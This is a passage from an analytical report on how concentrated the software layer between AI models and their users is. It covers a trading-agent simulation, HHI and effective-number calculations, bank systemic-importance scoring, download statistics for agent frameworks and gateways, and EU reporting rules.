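Kohli tested each remedy on the same simulated markets, clients and views, so the differences in results come from the remedies. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide falls caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | about 0% (±5) |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| A limit on agents' share of daily trading | −35% (±4) |
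| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

With different settings, some agents start selling at smaller price swings than others, so they don't all sell on the same day. The trading limit applies when agents account for more than 20% of a day's normal volume. Used alone, it was active on about 15% of days, but with the other two remedies in place, it was active on fewer than 1%. Adding random noise to the agents' views made things worse. Large amounts led to far more trading, cost clients money and increased the worst falls by 12%.

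The best remedy depends on the type of rule. Using different settings worked well against rules that respond to price swings but made no clear difference to rules that respond to losses, for which slower trading worked better. Kohli's own simplified theory had suggested the opposite, which is a reason not to rely on such theories alone.

The combined remedy reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, at no measurable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In 2020 the agents would have deepened the 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by about 2.5 points with the remedies. In 2008 they would have made the final low slightly shallower, because they sold early and began buying again before the bottom.

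Kohli proposes a fragility index that a regulator could calculate without knowing anything about individual clients:

10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here s is the day-to-day variation in the agents' combined net trading, as a share of normal volume, and σ is the market's daily volatility. Y is how strongly trades move prices, and κ is how strongly falling prices lead to further selling. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each of 240 simulated markets and used it to predict the worst falls in the second half. In markets kept aside for the test, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The feedback term barely improved the prediction, so most of the index's predictive power came from how much the agents traded together and how strongly prices responded.

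This test is easier than a real one would be, because the index uses the same square-root rule that the simulated markets follow. The study consists of one calibrated model by one independent researcher, and some of its results vary between batches of runs. The worst fall is 1.41% in one set and 1.95% in another for what appears to be the same main version, though comparisons on identical markets are less affected by this variation. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The model has no professional traders who buy cheap shares or sell ahead of the agents, and nobody yet has data on agents trading at this scale to check the results against.

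Still, the simulation is the best available test of whether similar models make agents sell together, and it counts against the simple claim that they do. It supports Gong's concern about agents that follow the same signals at the same speed, but suggests that differences between models do less to prevent a market-wide fall than Gong expects. The review's warning about a handful of models is better supported when the risk is false information from one provider or agents crowding into the same shares.

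Kohli varied the number of model providers but not the number of companies that supply the software around the models, which would normally contain the risk rules and place the trades. If most wealth managers used one hosted agent platform and kept its default settings, their agents could sell on the same day even if they ran on ten different models. Concentration among suppliers of this software might therefore matter even though concentration among model providers did not, but the simulation does not test this.

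Default settings could also synchronise ordinary work. Suppose 10,000 companies' invoice agents each make 20 payments a day. Spread evenly over eight hours, those payments would average about seven a second. If a popular framework starts every agent at 9:00 and each finishes within five minutes, the banks would receive about 670 a second. A random start time for each company would avoid the rush with almost no downside.

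## How concentration in the layer can be measured

Kohli's simulation contained a known number of model providers. In a real economy, nobody has a complete list of the software that companies' agents depend on, so anyone who wants to measure concentration has to start by making one. A regulator could do this in six steps:

1. Choose a service that people rely on.
2. List the components that deliver it, including indirect dependencies.
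3. Choose a unit in which to count use.
4. Calculate how concentrated that use is.
5. Remove each component on paper and work out what stops.
6. Add the time that users would need to replace it.

### From a service to a list of components

Suppose a regulator is concerned about the payments that companies' agents make to suppliers. For each payment route, the regulator lists the agent framework, gateway, connectors and credential store, then asks the vendors what their products contain. Starting from a service keeps the list short, because the regulator can leave out software that payments don't depend on, such as a tool that drafts advertisements.

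*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for keeping track of interdependent agents, offers a formal way to record dependencies. It treats the agents as points in a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every other agent that uses its output. An agent's descendants are all the agents that can be reached by following the arrows. The same definition works for software. If arrows lead from a routing library to three gateways, and from those gateways to 9,000 companies, all 9,000 are descendants of the library, even if some don't know it exists. The proposal requires a graph without loops so that the agents run in a clear order. Real supply chains do contain loops, for example when a cloud provider uses a gateway that runs in its own data centres, but a computer can still list the descendants if it visits each point only once.

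The regulator then has to decide what to count. If vendor A serves ten large manufacturers and vendor D serves a thousand small workshops, D has far more customers but may handle far fewer requests. It makes sense to count customers if the regulator wants to know how many small businesses might miss payroll, and to count money if the regulator is worried about the banks.

Studies often measure concentration in whatever unit the available data provide. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles and press releases. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations that supply, fund or work with each other in AI. Because it counts publicly reported relationships, a supplier that issues many press releases can look more important than one with the same sales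 that issues few. The researchers say their figures are not market shares, and expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the effective number

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. One supplier with the whole market gives the maximum of 100², or 10,000. Many equally small suppliers give a figure near zero. Some researchers use shares between 0 and 1 instead, which makes the maximum 1.

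Suppose four gateway vendors, A, B, C and D, handle 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the requests from payment agents. Then

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of suppliers, which is 3.3 here. The market is as concentrated with these four vendors' unequal shares as it would be with 3.3 vendors of equal share.

Economists use the HHI to study competition, but it also has a meaning for failures. If each vendor is down with probability *p*, then on average a share *p* of requests fails, whatever the vendors' market shares. The market shares affect how far the failures bunch together. If the vendors fail independently, the variance of the share of requests that fails is

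*p*(1 − *p*) × HHI / 10,000

so the four vendors produce the same swings as 3.3 equal vendors.

Now suppose the regulator's list shows that A, B and C all embed the same routing library. If the library fails, they behave like a single supplier with 90% of requests. The shares become 90% and 10%, the HHI is 8,100 + 100 = 8,200, and the effective number of suppliers is 1.2. Customers still see four brands with separate prices and support desks.

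The library raises the HHI by 5,200 points, the same increase as a merger of the three vendors would cause. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, US officials generally regard a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated, and presume that a merger in such a market is likely to increase market power if it adds more than 100 points. But nobody would review the library on these grounds, because the three vendors remain separate, competing companies.

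The thresholds are also a poor guide to the risk of failure. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* says they help officials identify mergers that may lessen competition. Four equal vendors would have an HHI of 2,500, and six would be needed to bring it below 1,800. Whether six vendors are enough to keep payments moving depends on how quickly customers can switch between them, which the HHI doesn't measure.

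In practice, the right figure for the four vendors is probably somewhere between 3,000 and 8,200, because A, B and C can also fail for reasons of their own, such as a fire in a data centre. If all four vendors are equally reliable and ρ is the correlation between the failures of A, B and C, the adjusted HHI is

3,000 + 5,200ρ

If the library causes half of these vendors' failures, ρ is about 0.5, the adjusted HHI is 5,600 and the effective number of vendors is 1.8. Kohli makes the same kind of correction for model providers whose views partly agree.

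An effective number is useful only if the suppliers it counts can replace each other. Cen and colleagues calculate an HHI of 0.020, or 200 on the larger scale, for all established ties between companies in their map. This corresponds to 51 equal companies and indicates low concentration, but the map includes chipmakers, cloud providers and data firms, and a company whose gateway has failed can't send its requests to a chipmaker.

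Other measures of concentration can move in the opposite direction to the HHI. Cen and colleagues also calculate the share of relationships held by the best-connected 10% of organisations, and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all organisations have equal shares and 1 if one organisation has everything. They write that both measures and the effective number rose over the years to mid-2026, and conclude that concentration increased, although a higher effective number means less concentration.

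Both trends can occur at once if many tiny vendors enter a market. If 90 newcomers with 0.01% of requests each join ten equal vendors, the top 10% of vendors becomes ten companies instead of one, and its share jumps from 10% to 99%. The effective number rises only from 10.0 to 10.2. It is the better measure here for someone worried about failures, because the newcomers barely change what happens when one of the original ten goes down.

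### Reach, the value of actions and time to a substitute

Unlike the HHI, which describes a whole group of suppliers, reach describes a single component. The routing library's reach is 90% of gateway requests. But the regulator started with a service, supplier payments, and not every payment uses a gateway. If 60% of agents' payments use one, and payments are spread across the vendors in the same proportions as requests, the library's failure stops 54% of agents' payments. If agents make a fifth of all supplier payments, the failure stops about 11% of the service.

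To simulate the removal of a component, the regulator deletes it from the graph and checks whether each company still has a complete route from invoice to bank. Suppose a tenth of the requests at A, B and C come from companies that also have a working account with D. If D can handle nearly twice its usual load, those companies can keep operating, and the library's reach falls from 90 to 81% of gateway requests. But if the library contains malicious code, the second account doesn't protect them, because the code has already run on their requests through A, B or C. The regulator therefore needs two simulations, one for outages and one for break-ins.

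So far every request has counted equally, whether it looks up a postcode or pays a £50,000 invoice. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan that would be lost and the amount at stake. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to agents by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its reach. The formula gives a good reason to weight components by what agents may do through them.

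The table adds this weighting to the example. Vendor A's customers mainly use their agents to search documents and draft messages, while D specialises in payments. The table also includes a small token service that issues the only tokens a certain group of banks accepts. Together, the agents pay £10 million per working hour, each in proportion to its payment limit.

| Component | Share of requests | Share of the money agents may pay | Working hours to a tested substitute | Payments delayed |
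|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing library in A, B and C | 90% | 40% | 4 | £16 million |
| Vendor A | 40% | 20% | 4 | £8 million |
| Vendor D | 10% | 60% | 1 | £6 million |
| Token service | 5% | 30% | 24 | £72 million |

The library ranks first by requests and the token service last. Vendor D ranks third by requests but first by the money that agents may pay. When the regulator also takes into account how long customers would need to switch, D drops to last, because its customers regularly practise paying through their banks' websites and need only an hour. The token service then ranks far ahead of the rest, because companies would have to arrange new credentials with each bank.

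The last column counts each hour of delay as equally harmful, which is rarely true. If payments are due by the end of an eight-hour day, an outage of D in the morning may harm nobody, but an outage of the token service makes every affected company miss the deadline. Components that take longer to replace than the work can be delayed are worth listing separately.

If credentials are stolen, the payment limits matter more than the hours needed to switch to a substitute. A thief with all the tokens stored at D could try to make payments on behalf of companies that account for 60% of the total limit, until somebody cancelled the tokens. The regulator would need to know how long cancelling them takes and whether D can do it centrally, as Salesloft and Salesforce did for Drift's Salesforce tokens.

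### What network centrality can miss

Few regulators have figures like those in the table. Finding out who supplies whom is easier, and researchers have several measures, known as centrality, that estimate each point's importance from the shape of the network. Degree is the number of links a point has. Betweenness reflects how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, gives more weight to links from well-linked points. Researchers can also count a point's descendants within two steps, which are its direct customers and their customers.

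Cen and colleagues applied all four measures to their map, and which company ranks first depends on the measure. Google has the most links (1,345) and the highest betweenness, OpenAI has the highest PageRank, and the chip designer NVIDIA has the most descendants within two steps (1,817).

These rankings partly reflect how the researchers searched. They began with 36 model providers and looked for documents about each one. The fifteen organisations with the most links are all on that list or own a company on it. No company that mainly supplies an agent framework or a gateway was on the list, so the map would probably understate such a company's importance even if everybody used its software. The researchers acknowledge this skew, and they could easily apply the method to a different list.

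TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's most advanced chips, is not among those fifteen, although NVIDIA would struggle to replace it. TSMC has few direct customers in AI, and degree counts each customer equally, no matter how easily it could switch suppliers. Cen and colleagues therefore also used SpringRank, which arranges organisations in a hierarchy with suppliers above the organisations they supply. TSMC ranks first, with a score of 1.60.

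SpringRank still does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing power, score 1.19 and 1.16, close behind TSMC, because they too are near the start of the chain, but their customers could probably rent from someone else. Cen and colleagues also restricted this ranking to organisations with at least 50 recorded ties, counting repeated ties between the same two organisations, so a small supplier could not appear.

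Centrality also underrates the token service in the example. The service links to the four vendors and a handful of banks, while a popular calendar connector might link to thousands of companies, so any measure based on the number of links or descendants would rank the connector higher. But removing the token service stops 30% of the money, while removing the connector only delays some meetings. Centrality can help a regulator decide where to look first, provided the regulator then removes components one at a time, including those with few links, and checks what stops.

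### How regulators score important banks

Since the financial crisis, bank supervisors have combined several measures of a bank's systemic importance into one score. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international rules for banks, scores banks in five categories: size, activity across borders, interconnectedness, substitutability and complexity. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The overall score is the average of the five categories, and a bank that scores 130 or more is classed as systemically important and has to hold extra capital.

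A bank might score 300 for size, 200 each for cross-border activity and interconnectedness, 100 for complexity and, because it processes a very large share of payments, 1,200 for substitutability. These scores average 400, but the Basel Committee counts no more than 500 points for substitutability, which lowers the average to 260. On the Committee's current scale, this cap reduces the bank's extra capital requirement from 2% to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets.

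The Basel Committee introduced this cap after finding in 2013 that the category had a greater effect than intended on banks dominant in payments, custody and underwriting. A score for the orchestration layer should not copy the cap, though it may be reasonable for banks, because the score's main purpose would be to find components that have no substitute. Averaging causes a similar problem even without a cap, because a component's small size can offset its lack of a substitute.

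The Committee also measures substitutability indirectly, by a bank's share of payments, custody, underwriting and trading, on the assumption that customers find it harder to replace a dominant supplier. This assumption would be wrong in the four-vendor example, where the library with 90% of requests takes four hours to replace and the token service with 5% takes 24 hours. A score for the layer would need actual recovery times, preferably from tests.

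The Committee scores the impact of a bank's failure but not the probability of failure, and this approach is well worth copying for software libraries. A library with an excellent security record would get the same score as a careless one with the same users. Leaving out probability makes sense because serious failures are too rare for it to be estimated reliably, and LiteLLM suffered its second compromise after it had rebuilt its release process.

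The Committee scores a banking group as a whole, including its subsidiaries. Scoring gateway companies the same way would give one score each to A, B, C and D, but none to the library that three of them use. Measuring concentration in the layer would require scores for shared pieces of code as well as for companies, even if the code belongs to a volunteer with no financial accounts to submit.

It would also need totals across all vendors. The Committee publishes the sums for the whole sample of banks, so each bank can work out its own score. A gateway vendor knows its own traffic, but it can't calculate its share without the other vendors' figures. Somebody would have to collect the number of requests, the payment limits and the contents of each product from all the vendors, in a common format.

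Vendors might adjust their figures for the day they are measured. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports that banks made sizeable changes to their positions, especially in derivatives, around the end of the year, when supervisors collect the data. Finadium reports that the Committee proposed using averages over the whole year instead. Companies could similarly lower their agents' payment limits for a day and then raise them again, so a score for the layer should use averages or measurements on random dates from the start.

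The scores used for global systemically important banks also change too slowly to be a model for this layer. The 2026 list named 29 banks, the same number as the year before, and only two moved between capital levels (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). The new capital requirements take effect in January 2028, and a routing library can gain or lose most of its users in less time than that. An annual score might be adequate for a large hosted platform with long contracts, but the list of code inside each product would need updating with every release.

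Supervisors can override the formula and add a bank whose score is below 130. The Committee expects this to be rare and requires well-documented evidence. Supervisors of the orchestration layer would probably have to rely more on judgement, at least at first, because the data are poor and the most dangerous component may look unimportant on every measure except recovery time.

### The Model Monoculture Risk Index

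Frimpong (2026), in *Model Monoculture Risk*, proposes an index for the financial system that explicitly includes software between models and their users. This March 2026 preprint, which has not been through peer review, defines three scores:

- *Model similarity* is higher when institutions use the same few models, training data and update schedules.
- *Market synchronisation* is higher when their AI systems lead them to adjust portfolios, credit or risk limits together.
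- *Middleware concentration* is higher when they rely on the same cloud services and AI platforms and have few alternatives to fall back on.

The index is a function of the three scores multiplied together. In Frimpong's example, shared middleware quickly delivers an update to a widely used model, which makes many asset managers' risk tools more pessimistic at once, and their systems sell the same assets. The selling would be less synchronised if the managers used different models or received updates at different times. The scores are multiplied to reflect this, since a low score for any of the three keeps the index low.

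But multiplying the scores works badly for outages and stolen credentials. Suppose a supervisor scores each item from 1 to 10. In one financial system, all institutions use the same gateway but have different models and trade differently, so the gateway scores 10, the other two items score 2 each, and the product is 40. In another, all three items score 4 and the product is 64. The index ranks the second system as riskier, although a failed gateway would stop every institution's agents in the first.

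Frimpong divides the possible results into four zones: low scores on everything, high model similarity alone, high model similarity with high market synchronisation, and high scores on everything. None of them covers high middleware concentration alone. This omission is odd, because the preprint lists shared-vendor outages first among the dangers that firms' own model checks miss. The LiteLLM releases and the Drift thefts would belong in such a zone, since the victims' choice of AI model made no difference.

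The preprint does not give a scale for the scores, weights for the indicators or any data, so two supervisors could reach different results for the same system. Some of the indicators also overlap. For example, synchronised updates raise the model score, and the preprint describes middleware as a cause of them, so one fact may count twice. Frimpong presents the index as a qualitative framework and leaves the function for later work.

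The measure is more useful as a checklist. Without assigning scores, a supervisor could ask a bank how many of its main processes call outside AI services and what alternatives it has. Reporting the three results separately would be better than multiplying them, because low figures for the other two could not then hide a high figure for middleware.

### Settings, credentials and untested fallbacks

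The HHI and the effective number don't capture settings that vendors share. Suppose the regulator finds 100 equal gateway vendors with no code in common. Both measures equal 100, which indicates very low concentration. But 80 of the vendors might have copied the same settings from a popular guide, so that their gateways retry a failed request five times without waiting. When a model provider slows down, four-fifths of the market would then flood it with retries. In Kohli's simulation, too, the worst market falls depended on common settings, not on how concentrated the model providers were.

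The regulator could calculate an HHI for settings instead of suppliers, and here it would be at least 6,400. But the regulator would have to know in advance that the retry setting was important. A gateway may have hundreds of settings, and people often learn which one matters only after it causes a failure.

Shared credentials can undo diversification. If the furniture maker has accounts with vendors A and D, it appears to have two independent gateways, but it may have given both vendors the same key to its account with a model provider. If the key leaks from A, the furniture maker has to cancel it, and D stops working as well. Using a separate key for each vendor would easily solve this. A regulator would find it hard to check whether companies do so, because a central record of which vendors hold which companies' keys would be very attractive to thieves.

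A contract with a second vendor also counts towards diversity, whether or not switching to that vendor would work in an emergency. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, where applicable, conduct or require chaos testing, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds. This would reveal an expired key on the backup account or a prompt that does not work with the second model.

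Testing companies one at a time can still give false reassurance. If every customer of A, B and C has named D as its fallback, each of them can switch to D on an ordinary day, but D faces ten times its normal load when the library fails. Shelby argues that companies have to consider such correlations across the sector when they assess substitutes, and that no single firm can fully observe them. A realistic test would need many companies to switch on the same day, starting with small groups and gradually enlarging them so that the test doesn't bring D down.

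## How concentrated the layer is on the available data

Calculating an HHI for the real orchestration layer would require each supplier's share of use, which public figures rarely include. Most report either a component's downloads or its presence, meaning the percentage of organisations that have it installed. Squaring and adding presence figures would not produce a meaningful HHI, because a company can have three gateway libraries installed and send every request through a fourth gateway that it rents. The figures also come mostly from security vendors, the projects themselves or their investors, all of whom benefit from large numbers.

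### Agent frameworks

Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) has the broadest figures on frameworks. During 2025 the security company searched hundreds of thousands of cloud environments (the machines, storage and accounts that customers rent from providers such as Amazon). It found that at least 57% of organisations were running some agent technology themselves and that no framework was dominant. Wiz says LangGraph, OpenAI Agents and Google ADK have meaningful adoption but doesn't give their shares. It describes its percentages as lower bounds and warns against treating them as worldwide adoption rates.

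Even in a fragmented market, products can share code. LangChain and LangGraph have the same developers and both build on a package called langchain-core, so a flaw in that package can affect users of either framework.

Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) gives a much lower share of organisations with an agent framework, 20.4% in one place and 21.8% in another. It draws on more than 500 scans of customers' systems in the last quarter of 2025. Much of the gap between 57% and about 20% probably arises because Wiz examined what was installed in the cloud, which can include other companies' products, while Snyk mainly examined customers' code. Neither sample is random, since each consists of the vendor's own customers.

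Software that arrives inside other products can be a large part of the total. Wiz found AI models running on customers' own systems in 63% of organisations, and 18% of those had them only as part of third-party software. About 11% of all the organisations were therefore running AI models they may never have chosen.

LangChain's download totals are the usual evidence that it leads the market. Contrary Research, part of a venture capital firm, gives 28 million downloads a month by December 2024. LangChain's chief executive later claimed 72.3 million in one month, in VentureBeat's *Reduce model integration costs while scaling AI*. In October 2025 LangChain reported 90 million a month while announcing a $125 million investment. Two of its investors repeated that number, in IVP's *LangChain the platform for the enterprise AI agent era* and Huang's *LangChain*, written for Sequoia, but repeating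 it adds no evidence. By May 2026, pepy.tech's *langchain-core*, a page of download statistics, showed 117.6 million in 30 days.

The apparent quadrupling of use in 17 months is based on figures that don't all measure the same thing. The 90 million figure adds the langchain and langgraph packages together, so a developer who installs both is counted twice. The 117.6 million figure is for langchain-core alone.

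Comparisons with rivals are no more reliable. Keenable's *Google ADK leads recent Python downloads with 28.6M in 30 days* (2026), a machine-generated comparison of four frameworks, ranks Google's first only because it had no recent figure for LangChain. The May figure for langchain-core is about four times Google's. None of the four projects publishes its number of active users.

### What a download counts

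PyPI doesn't display download totals, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* describes them as highly inaccurate and not particularly useful. A start-up whose build server keeps no local copies and rebuilds its only agent 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads to a package's total in a 30-day month. A bank with 2,000 agents might download each new version once to an internal server, called a mirror, and install the package for every agent from there. If four new versions came out that month, the bank would add four downloads.

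Automated builds account for a substantial but uncertain share of downloads. In a Python forum thread, *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, one participant puts them at 10–30% of monthly downloads for Wagtail, a website publishing system, and 20–50% for FastAPI, a tool for building web services. Another recalls from his own conference talk that they were over 80% of all PyPI downloads, but his slide apparently said 27%. If langchain-core is like FastAPI, people and unlabelled machines account for 59 to 94 million of its 117.6 million downloads. The number downloaded by people could be lower, because these shares depend on installation programs labelling automated builds correctly.

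Frequent releases also raise download totals, because a computer can usually reinstall a version from its own stored copy but has to download each new one. One example in the thread is a code-checking tool that gets far more downloads than a stable rival because it releases so often. LiteLLM's total gets the same boost, since it went from version 1.82 in March 2026 to 1.107 in October.

Mirrors distort the figures for rare and popular packages in opposite directions. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of malicious packages with misleading names, notes that bots and mirrors regularly download every package, and that most packages on PyPI had fewer than 350 downloads a week. Some of those packages may have had hardly any users. For popular packages, mirrors probably hide real use because they don't report the downloads they serve, according to PyPI Stats, a website that publishes download counts.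 On one day listed in the forum thread, recognisable mirror programs made about 0.3% of 1.85 billion downloads. They therefore add almost nothing to LangChain's total, but the number of installations they supplied is unknown.

Researchers can remove some of this noise. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of whether signs of popularity affect downloads, excludes downloads by known bots and mirrors. The remaining count may still include build servers, which often use the same installation program as people. Even an exact count of installations would not show which ones a company needs in order to pay its suppliers.

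The version figures are more useful for judging how fast a bad release could spread. No version of langchain-core accounted for more than 5.5% of its downloads over the quarter, and two older versions were among the four most popular. Many users would therefore not have installed a malicious new release. However, the newest version had probably been available for only part of the quarter, so its share of downloads would have been higher by the end.

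### Gateways and the 36% figure

Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026), an article about the March compromise, reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. The one sentence that gives this figure refers to Wiz's own data but doesn't describe the sample or define "present". By September, Wiz was putting the share at roughly a third, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026).

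This is better evidence than downloads because Wiz can see inside its customers' systems. But LiteLLM often arrives as an indirect dependency, as it did on the FutureSearch engineer's laptop. It might carry every model request in an environment or be installed only on a test machine that nobody has used for months. If it carries live requests in a quarter of the environments that contain it, its failure would interrupt agents in 9% of all environments, rising to 36% if it carries them in every environment that contains it.

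An unused copy of LiteLLM can put credentials at as much risk as a busy one, because malicious code like that in March's version 1.82.8 can run without anyone using the software. The 36% figure is therefore more relevant to a malicious release than to an outage, although it leaves out developers' laptops and includes environments that wouldn't have installed the new version.

It is also weak evidence of LiteLLM's share of the gateway market. A search of installed software could miss companies that rent a hosted gateway, because they may have no gateway software in their own cloud environments. Finding out how many companies depend on hosted gateways would require traffic figures from the operators.

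According to Expert Insights, Wiz found that nearly one in ten LiteLLM gateways open to the public internet still accepted the default key. An attacker could try that key on every exposed gateway without compromising a LiteLLM release.

### MCP and connectors

Wiz found MCP servers in at least 80% of cloud environments, whereas Snyk found them in 18.2% of organisations, or 19.7% elsewhere in its report. Both figures measure adoption of the MCP specification, so they don't show whether companies rely on the same few connectors or on thousands of different ones. The higher figure suggests that a flaw in the specification, or in the software kits developers use to implement it, could affect a large share of companies. The danger from a single malicious connector, such as postmark-mcp, depends on how many companies use it.

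Connectors are hard to count from outside. Wiz found that 5% of environments with an MCP server had at least one reachable from the internet, or about 4% of all environments. (SiliconANGLE (2026) reported this as 5% of all environments.) A scan of the public internet would therefore miss the servers in most companies, as well as those on employees' laptops. A count of public directories could be too high, because developers can list connectors that nobody uses. OX Security's estimate of more than 200,000 exposed servers helps show how many machines outsiders might attack, but it doesn't measure how many connectors companies depend on.

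In Snyk's data, about 82% of the tools that agents use came from third-party packages, and companies wrote the rest themselves. This supports the premise that companies rely on other people's code, but it doesn't show whether they rely on the same code, because the number of users of each package is missing.

### Hosted agent platforms and a comparison with models

Hosted agent platforms run mainly on the vendor's machines, so scans of customers' systems are a poor way to count them. Wiz reports that at least 81% of organisations use managed AI services, which a provider runs for them, and that at least 40% use managed models to support agents or automated workflows. The 40% figure only roughly indicates how many use agent platforms, because a company can use a managed model and run the agent program itself.

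Vendors' own customer figures are also hard to interpret. LangChain claims that 35% of the Fortune 500, or 175 large companies, use its services, but a company might count as a user because one team pays to monitor a trial project. Google's count of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the Drift thefts is closer to what a regulator needs, because it concerns access to customers' data.

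A platform can also spread a weakness to the software that customers build on it. In September 2025, Wiz found that about one in five organisations using "vibe-coding" platforms, where people describe an application and AI writes it, had security problems caused by shared defaults. The platforms had repeated the same mistakes in many different applications.

For AI models, the usual figure is that three providers account for over 80% of enterprise use. Trout and colleagues give it as a share of "deployments" and cite another publication for it, so their paper is not an independent measurement. Snyk's scans give a lower figure. OpenAI (43.6%), Google (15.5%) and Anthropic (3.5%) together accounted for 62.6% of the AI services it found in customers' systems. A count of services can differ greatly from a count of requests or spending, because one application may use a model far more than another.

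The two figures are closer than they look when converted to effective numbers of providers. If three providers have 80% of the market, the effective number is at most 4.7, which assumes that the three have equal shares and the rest are tiny. Snyk's shares give about 4.4, because OpenAI is so far ahead of the others. Frameworks and gateways have no comparable published shares, so their concentration can't be compared with that of models. They may also share cloud providers, in which case a single outage like Amazon's in October 2025 could stop several gateway brands.

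### Is concentration rising?

Adoption is rising in Wiz's data. The share of organisations using managed AI services grew from 74% in early 2025 to at least 81%, and self-hosted agent technology had been largely absent from production systems a year earlier. MCP was published in 2024 and reached most of the cloud environments in Wiz's data in little more than a year, so the layer has become more concentrated, at least in its specifications.

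The evidence for individual products is much weaker. LiteLLM's presence went from 36% to roughly a third over six months, which could be a small fall or rounding. The March compromise does not seem to have driven many users away, unless the September figure relies on old data. The growth in LangChain's downloads doesn't show that its share is rising, because the whole framework market is growing and Google and OpenAI now offer their own frameworks. The trends in Cen and colleagues' supply-chain map are mixed, so they are also inconclusive.

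A component can become more important to the economy without gaining market share. Suppose 40% of companies with agents use the same framework. If the share of companies with agents grows from 20% to 60%, the share of all companies using the framework grows from 8% to 24%, while the HHI stays the same. A regulator therefore needs to track adoption as well as concentration.

### Personal agents and the fear of monopoly

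The fear that a few companies will come to control AI agents is strongest for personal agents, which shop, book and send messages for individuals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business all now offer such agents. *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a November 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, predicts that today's large technology companies will control this market too. Colville (2026) presents the report's argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*.

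*AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, by von Thun, a co-author of the report, explains why. AI models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, so their developers need another way to keep customers. An agent that knows a person's preferences and is connected to their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave than a chatbot. Google, Meta and Microsoft can also bundle agents with products that people already use, and restrict rivals' access to those products. Colville's article charts how the companies tie their AI assistants to the rest of their business, and the chart lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products.

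Some evidence points against lock-in. von Thun concedes that the market is still competitive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have entered it without a dominant phone operating system or email service. *Agentic Information Future*, from KGI, a research initiative at Georgetown University, raises the possibility that agents will disrupt or even replace search engines and social media as gatekeepers. According to *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI*, the EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the largest operating-system companies to give rival agents the same access to phone and computer features as their own agents get. MCP also makes it easier for a new agent to use existing connectors, although it doesn't transfer everything the old agent has learned about its user. The lock-in argument is plausible, but for now it is a forecast, and von Thun gives no data on how often people change agents, which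 would be the best test of it.

Most of the harms the institute describes would come from an agent that works as its owner intends. The owner could charge shops high commissions, favour advertisers or influence which news people see. Competition between six equally popular agents might prevent much of this, but if all six used the same payment connector, its failure could still stop them all from making purchases at once. Von Thun also briefly mentions coordinated purchases and investments that could threaten financial stability. In Kohli's simulation, that danger depended little on the number of model providers.

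The two concerns overlap when bundling leaves users without a fallback. If a person's agent, email and calendar all depend on one company's login service, an outage stops the agent and makes it hard to do the same tasks by hand. But a remedy for one concern can worsen the other. Von Thun recommends requiring agents to work with other companies' services so people can switch easily. This would help users replace a failed agent, but it would also encourage more products to adopt a common specification and so share any flaws in it.

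The table separates direct counts from estimates and claims for each component, and includes models for comparison.

| Component | Measured | Estimated or claimed | Left open by these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent frameworks | Present in at least 57% of organisations (Wiz, 2025 data) and about 20% (Snyk, late 2025); 117.6 million downloads of langchain-core in 30 days (May 2026) | No framework is dominant (Wiz) | Each framework's share of the agents in daily use |
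| Gateways | LiteLLM present in 36% of cloud environments (Wiz, March 2026) | Roughly a third by September 2026 | How many companies send live requests through LiteLLM, and how many rely on hosted gateways |
| MCP and connectors | Servers in at least 80% of cloud environments (Wiz) and about 18% of organisations (Snyk) | More than 200,000 servers exposed to the internet (OX Security, April 2026) | How use is divided among individual connectors |
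| Hosted agent platforms | Managed models support agents or automated workflows at 40% or more of organisations (Wiz) | 35% of the Fortune 500 use LangChain's services (its own claim, October 2025) | How much essential work depends on each platform, and how long customers would need to move it |
| AI models, for comparison | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supply 62.6% of AI services found (Snyk) | Three providers account for over 80% of deployments (Trout and colleagues, 2026) | Each provider's share of the tasks that people rely on |

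## How regulators and insurers monitor shared dependencies

Most published statistics on the orchestration layer come from security companies, which can see only their own customers' systems. Financial supervisors, by contrast, can order every bank and insurer in a country to report what it depends on. But these reports can be no more accurate or complete than the firms' own records, and some dependencies that firms record never reach the authority that monitors the whole system.

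### What a bank has to record

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has some of the most detailed reporting rules. It has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, and it covers all information and communication technology (ICT). Shelby points out that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as ICT, so a bank's AI agents come under the same rules on testing, incidents and suppliers as its databases.

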